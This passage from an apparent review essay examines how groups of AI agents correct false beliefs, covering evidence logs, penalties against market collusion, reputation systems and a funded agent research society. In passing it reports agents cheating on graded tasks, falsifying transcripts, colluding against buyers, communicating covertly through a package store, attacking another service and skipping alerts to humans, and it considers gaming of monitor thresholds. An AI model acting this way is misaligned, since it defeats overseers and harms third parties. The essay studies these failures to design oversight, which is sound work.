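*b*ₜ₊₁ = *O*(*b*ₜ, *S*) + *γλ* ∇log *P*(*b*ₜ),

where *O*(*b*ₜ, *S*) is the belief after the agent has taken in the new information *S*, and the last term pulls it toward what the group believes. *λ* sets the strength of that pull. *γ* lies between 0 and 1, and it falls when the apparent agreement comes from related sources, rests on weak evidence, looks coordinated, or exists only within one cluster of agents. If *γ* is 0, the group's agreement has no effect at all.

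In this position paper, Li and colleagues mainly argue for an approach, and their simulations of group deception use assumed probabilities rather than real conversations between agents. They also built a small prototype. On a test of deception with images and text, it reduced unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2% of 1,013 cases and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless ones. In 400 cases where an attacker tried to make an agent use a harmful tool, it reduced successful attacks from 6.5% to zero. Neither test shows that a group with such a log drops more of its false beliefs.

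The firewall might well have accepted the July belief about the scorer, because a published paper is respectable evidence and nobody was trying to manipulate the agents. The evidence trail would have been more useful, because it could have shown that the confirmations all led back to the same paper. It would also help agents find the conclusions they had drawn from a false claim, as even a partial record did in Chae and colleagues' study.

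Li and colleagues acknowledge that the extra layer could be brittle and block legitimate messages. They also worry about privacy, since a system that estimates how easily people change their minds could help somebody manipulate them. A more basic difficulty is that a language model has to fill in the log, and if it misjudges the quality of the evidence, the log will record that misjudgement as a precise number.

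### Rules with automatic penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested rules in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by an agent, repeatedly decide how much of two goods to make, and prices fall as output rises. The firms can't talk to each other, but they can divide the market by each concentrating on one good, which keeps prices and profits high at the buyers' expense.

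The study compared markets without rules, markets where each agent's prompt contained a written constitution that forbade collusion, and markets with enforcement. With enforcement, a simple program with no language model checked the firms' public output for signs of collusion, such as each firm dominating one good. Another program applied penalties from a published list. A firm got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension. It could regain good standing by competing again.

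Severe collusion occurred in 50.0% of the 90 runs without rules, 44.4% of the 90 with a constitution and 5.6% of the 90 with enforcement. The small improvement with the constitution was not reliable, and when both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, they colluded more with the constitution than without it. Enforcement reduced average collusion in all six combinations of models. Agents still often acted in ways the programs penalized, with at least one penalty in 81 of the 90 enforcement runs and 427 fines in total.

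Penalties deter a firm that cares only about profit if

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the cost of the penalty, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. In the simulated city described in *Guardrails Between Agents*, agents reported too few crimes to meet a condition like this. The market program saw every firm's output and did not have to wait for a report.

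The enforcement program punished firms for the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. Agents might have learned to avoid those patterns without fully competing, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents could exploit the fixed thresholds. Total profits fell by 16% compared with the markets without rules, which suggests more competition, although fines account for part of the drop. The firms under enforcement also got a new notice about their status every round, whereas the constitution never changed, so some of the benefit could come from this feedback.

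This study concerns conduct rather than belief, since a firm can start making both goods to avoid a fine without changing its views about the market. Fines for false beliefs could easily backfire, because agents might stop sharing their guesses. For most claims, there is also no program that can look up the truth. A safer rule might penalise agents for presenting an untested claim as tested, which software could check against a log.

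### Reputation

Anthropic argues that human societies don't rely on everybody being a good judge of whom to trust. Courts discount the word of a witness who stands to gain, but they also protect a lone witness. People who manipulate others risk their reputation, and peer review weighs an author's claims against a reviewer's objections. These institutions make misplaced trust and misplaced suspicion more likely to come to light by changing what people gain or lose by misleading others, not by making people better at recognising the truth. Agents, by contrast, have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

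Such institutions might catch liars without leading the group to ignore a lone agent that is right, but Anthropic bases this on human history and did not test the institutions on AI agents.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a kind of reputation in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. In one of their games, an agent can give up some of its own payoff to help another agent that it will never meet again. The agent that needed help then posts a public message about what happened, in one of five tones that range from praise to harsh criticism. Selfish agents have a reason to help if later agents refuse to help those with bad reputations. If the helper gives up 1 unit of payoff and the recipient gains 4, cooperation can last when an agent values the next round at least a quarter as much as the current one.

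This public gossip consistently increased cooperation across eight models, and the agents gradually shut out those that never helped. They could also check gossip against their own experience, which gave some protection against lies. Gossip can still fail, because if every agent expects the others to ignore it, none has a reason to help. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, mention an earlier experiment in which reputation sustained cooperation over generations of agents for only one of three model families.

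An agent that has been helpful can still be wrong, and a good record can make its mistakes more influential. Suppose three agents in a group of ten have earned three votes each, while the other seven have one each. The three can then outvote the rest by nine to seven, even if their answer is obviously wrong. An attacker could exploit this by answering honestly for a while before starting to mislead.

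Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *MiniRep* by combining an agent's past record with a small language model's check of its current answer. They also limited the total influence of copies of the same model. When three of ten agents tried to mislead the group about mathematics problems, the method averaged 62.0% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. On programming tasks, its advantage over the best alternative was only 0.2 points under attack, and without attackers it was slightly worse.

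The agents did not discuss their answers in this test, so it shows how a group can choose a better answer but not whether agents correct each other. Agents also earn part of their score by agreeing with the others, so if most share a mistake, those that repeat it could gain reputation while the one that objects loses it. In July, the board's busiest organiser would probably have had an excellent reputation for useful work, but it was wrong about the scorer.

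### Paying agents to check

Asaria and colleagues built a research community in which agents compete for funding to do experiments, including experiments that test other agents' claims. A human, the "mayor", publishes calls for proposals with a budget but does not assign work. Each principal investigator, a senior agent in a lab, either writes a proposal or explains why the work isn't worth doing, and the system keeps both kinds of reply. Three AI judges then score every proposal separately. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether the idea is bold enough.

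The system also tries to keep agents from all following the same path. "Mavericks" avoid approaches that others have taken, "followers" extend promising results, and "skeptics" try to repeat or refute them. Labs present their work at occasional conferences, so an early result doesn't immediately draw every agent in the same direction. Skeptics can't exchange messages with the agents whose work they check, and a negative result counts as a contribution. These rules should help agents notice errors and speak up, because challenging a result brings in funding instead of taking time from an agent's own task.

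About ten thousand agents have done research in this system. They filed roughly 150 proposals, of which a few tens received funding. The mayor asked them to improve pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from large amounts of text, and the labs converged on enlarging a small trained model instead of training a large one from scratch. One lab found a modest saving but couldn't say whether training the small model should count against it. Another found that whether the method saved anything depended on how one counted.

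A lab that had no stake in the earlier result then rebuilt the whole experiment and included the small model's computation. It reported an advantage more than twice as large as in the earlier paper, with about 30% less computation for the same quality. Other labs that tested the claim did not all agree. The mayor has opened another call to settle the matter.

The agents noticed a weakness in a claim and tested it without being assigned to. But they have not yet dropped any beliefs, and the mayor helped by basing later calls on the questions in the labs' papers. Asaria and colleagues have not compared this system with unorganised agents that use the same amount of computing, so it is unclear whether the institutions caused the checking or a large group of capable agents would have done it anyway.

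One small call in the system drew nearly a hundred proposals, since writing one takes an agent almost no effort, and reviewers could struggle to keep up. An agent looking through jobs on the shared computers also mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. Asaria and colleagues expect early success to attract more funding regardless of merit. Their remedy is a lottery among proposals near the funding line whenever the judges can see reputations.

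They also recommend giving agents a purpose, such as advancing a field, instead of a fixed result to achieve. They asked one group for a proof, checkable by hand, of tighter limits on a number that mathematicians have long tried to determine. The group reported that it had found no proof and explained where each method got stuck. The OpenAI agents given impossible tasks could not similarly succeed by reporting that a task was impossible.

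### A design for the false belief about the scorer

Nobody has tested the following design. It is an inference from these studies, applied to the OpenAI agents' belief that a scorer would read their transcripts. It assumes a team with permission to share notes, which the agents in July did not have.

The first agent to rely on the belief would log it. The entry would name the published paper as the source, mark the belief as untested on OpenAI's own grader, and describe what would disprove it, such as the grader passing an answer that plainly came from a shortcut. Any agent that built a plan on the belief would add that plan to the entry. An agent that had only read the same paper would add no evidence. Software would attach the entry to every message that used the belief, so the founder's successor would have seen that the belief was a guess.

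The list of plans would also help set the budget for a test. Let *W* be the amount of work that depends on the claim, *q* the chance that the claim is false, *d* the chance that a test would reveal this, and *C* the cost of the test. Testing saves effort on average if

*qdW* > *C*.

Suppose 100 agents each plan ten hours of work that would be pointless if the claim were false. If the claim has a 20% chance of being false, and a test would catch the error half the time when it is, testing saves 100 hours on average. A simple rule could reserve 2% of the planned work for testing, or 20 hours in this case.

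An agent whose own plans did not depend on the claim would run the test, preferably one running on a different model. It would get the same credit whatever it found. The agents had no practice scorer in July, but if the operator provided one, the tester could submit the right answer to a practice task twice, once after solving the task as intended and once after taking a shortcut. A scorer that reads transcripts should reject only the second submission.

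The tester should ask a human when no permitted test exists, when a test could damage somebody else's system or ruin an agent's task, or when the answer affects what the agents are allowed to do. All of these conditions applied in July. OpenAI could have answered the question in minutes. It might also have refused, since details of the grader can help agents cheat. In that case, the claim should have stayed marked as unknown. Agents could do other work while they wait for an answer, but they should not take silence as permission.

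Humans could not answer every question. If 1,200 agents each asked one question a day and each answer took five minutes, answering them all would take 100 hours a day. Software would have to merge duplicate questions and forward those with the most work or the greatest possible harm depending on the answer.

If the claim turned out to be false, every agent listed in the entry would receive the correction and the evidence for it. A notification alone would not be enough, since most models in the Moltbook probe seldom wrote anything like a repair unless they could read the criticism. A designated lead would then check that the agents had stopped the affected work, because an agent may acknowledge a correction and continue the work anyway. The design would also need a way to hold back messages that present the claim as proven, since the filter that Xie and colleagues tested helped little when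 it could only examine messages.

The process is probably weakest at the start, when agents have to log their assumptions. They may not log one that seems too obvious to question, and the agents in July had understood the paper correctly. A lead could reduce this risk by regularly asking what would make the group's largest project pointless. An agent with something to hide has even less reason to keep an honest log.

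### When better correction serves a bad aim

If the design had worked, the agents would have learned in July that the scorer ignored their transcripts. They would have lost their main reason for attacking Hugging Face, but many of them could also have cheated successfully by submitting the flags they had worked out, which their false belief about the scorer had kept them from doing.

More generally, a group that corrects its factual errors becomes better at whatever it is trying to do. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents on the message board reached several milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. One was developing effective tools for falsifying transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. If the agents had also quickly corrected their belief about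 the scorer, they could have put this effort into something more useful to them.

Keeping agents misinformed is a poor defence, because nobody can control which errors they make or what those errors lead them to do. It is better to combine factual checks with limits on conduct and a way to reach humans. The log would need a separate entry for what the agents are allowed to do. The task instructions told them to use only the named flaw, so a flag they worked out instead was not a legitimate answer, whether or not anybody checked.

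A written limit is unlikely to be enough, since the constitution had little effect in the simulated market. Some limits have to work without the agents' consent. Asaria and colleagues point out that a society of agents could rewrite its own calls and review rules, because these are only text, but could not enlarge its pool of computing power. They therefore see that pool as the natural place for human control. But such limits protect only what the designers thought to include. The agents in July, for example, communicated through a shared store of software packages that nobody had intended as a message board.

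Someone also has to be responsible for alerting humans, since some of the few agents that considered raising the alarm in July decided it wasn't their job. A safety lead with a duty to report would remove that excuse. But the teams in *Aligning AI Teams* were cooperative, so their results don't show whether a lead would report colleagues that had already agreed on a harmful plan. In Shen and colleagues' consulting teams, agents worked around those that refused to take part, so a lead would also need the power to halt the work until a human responds.
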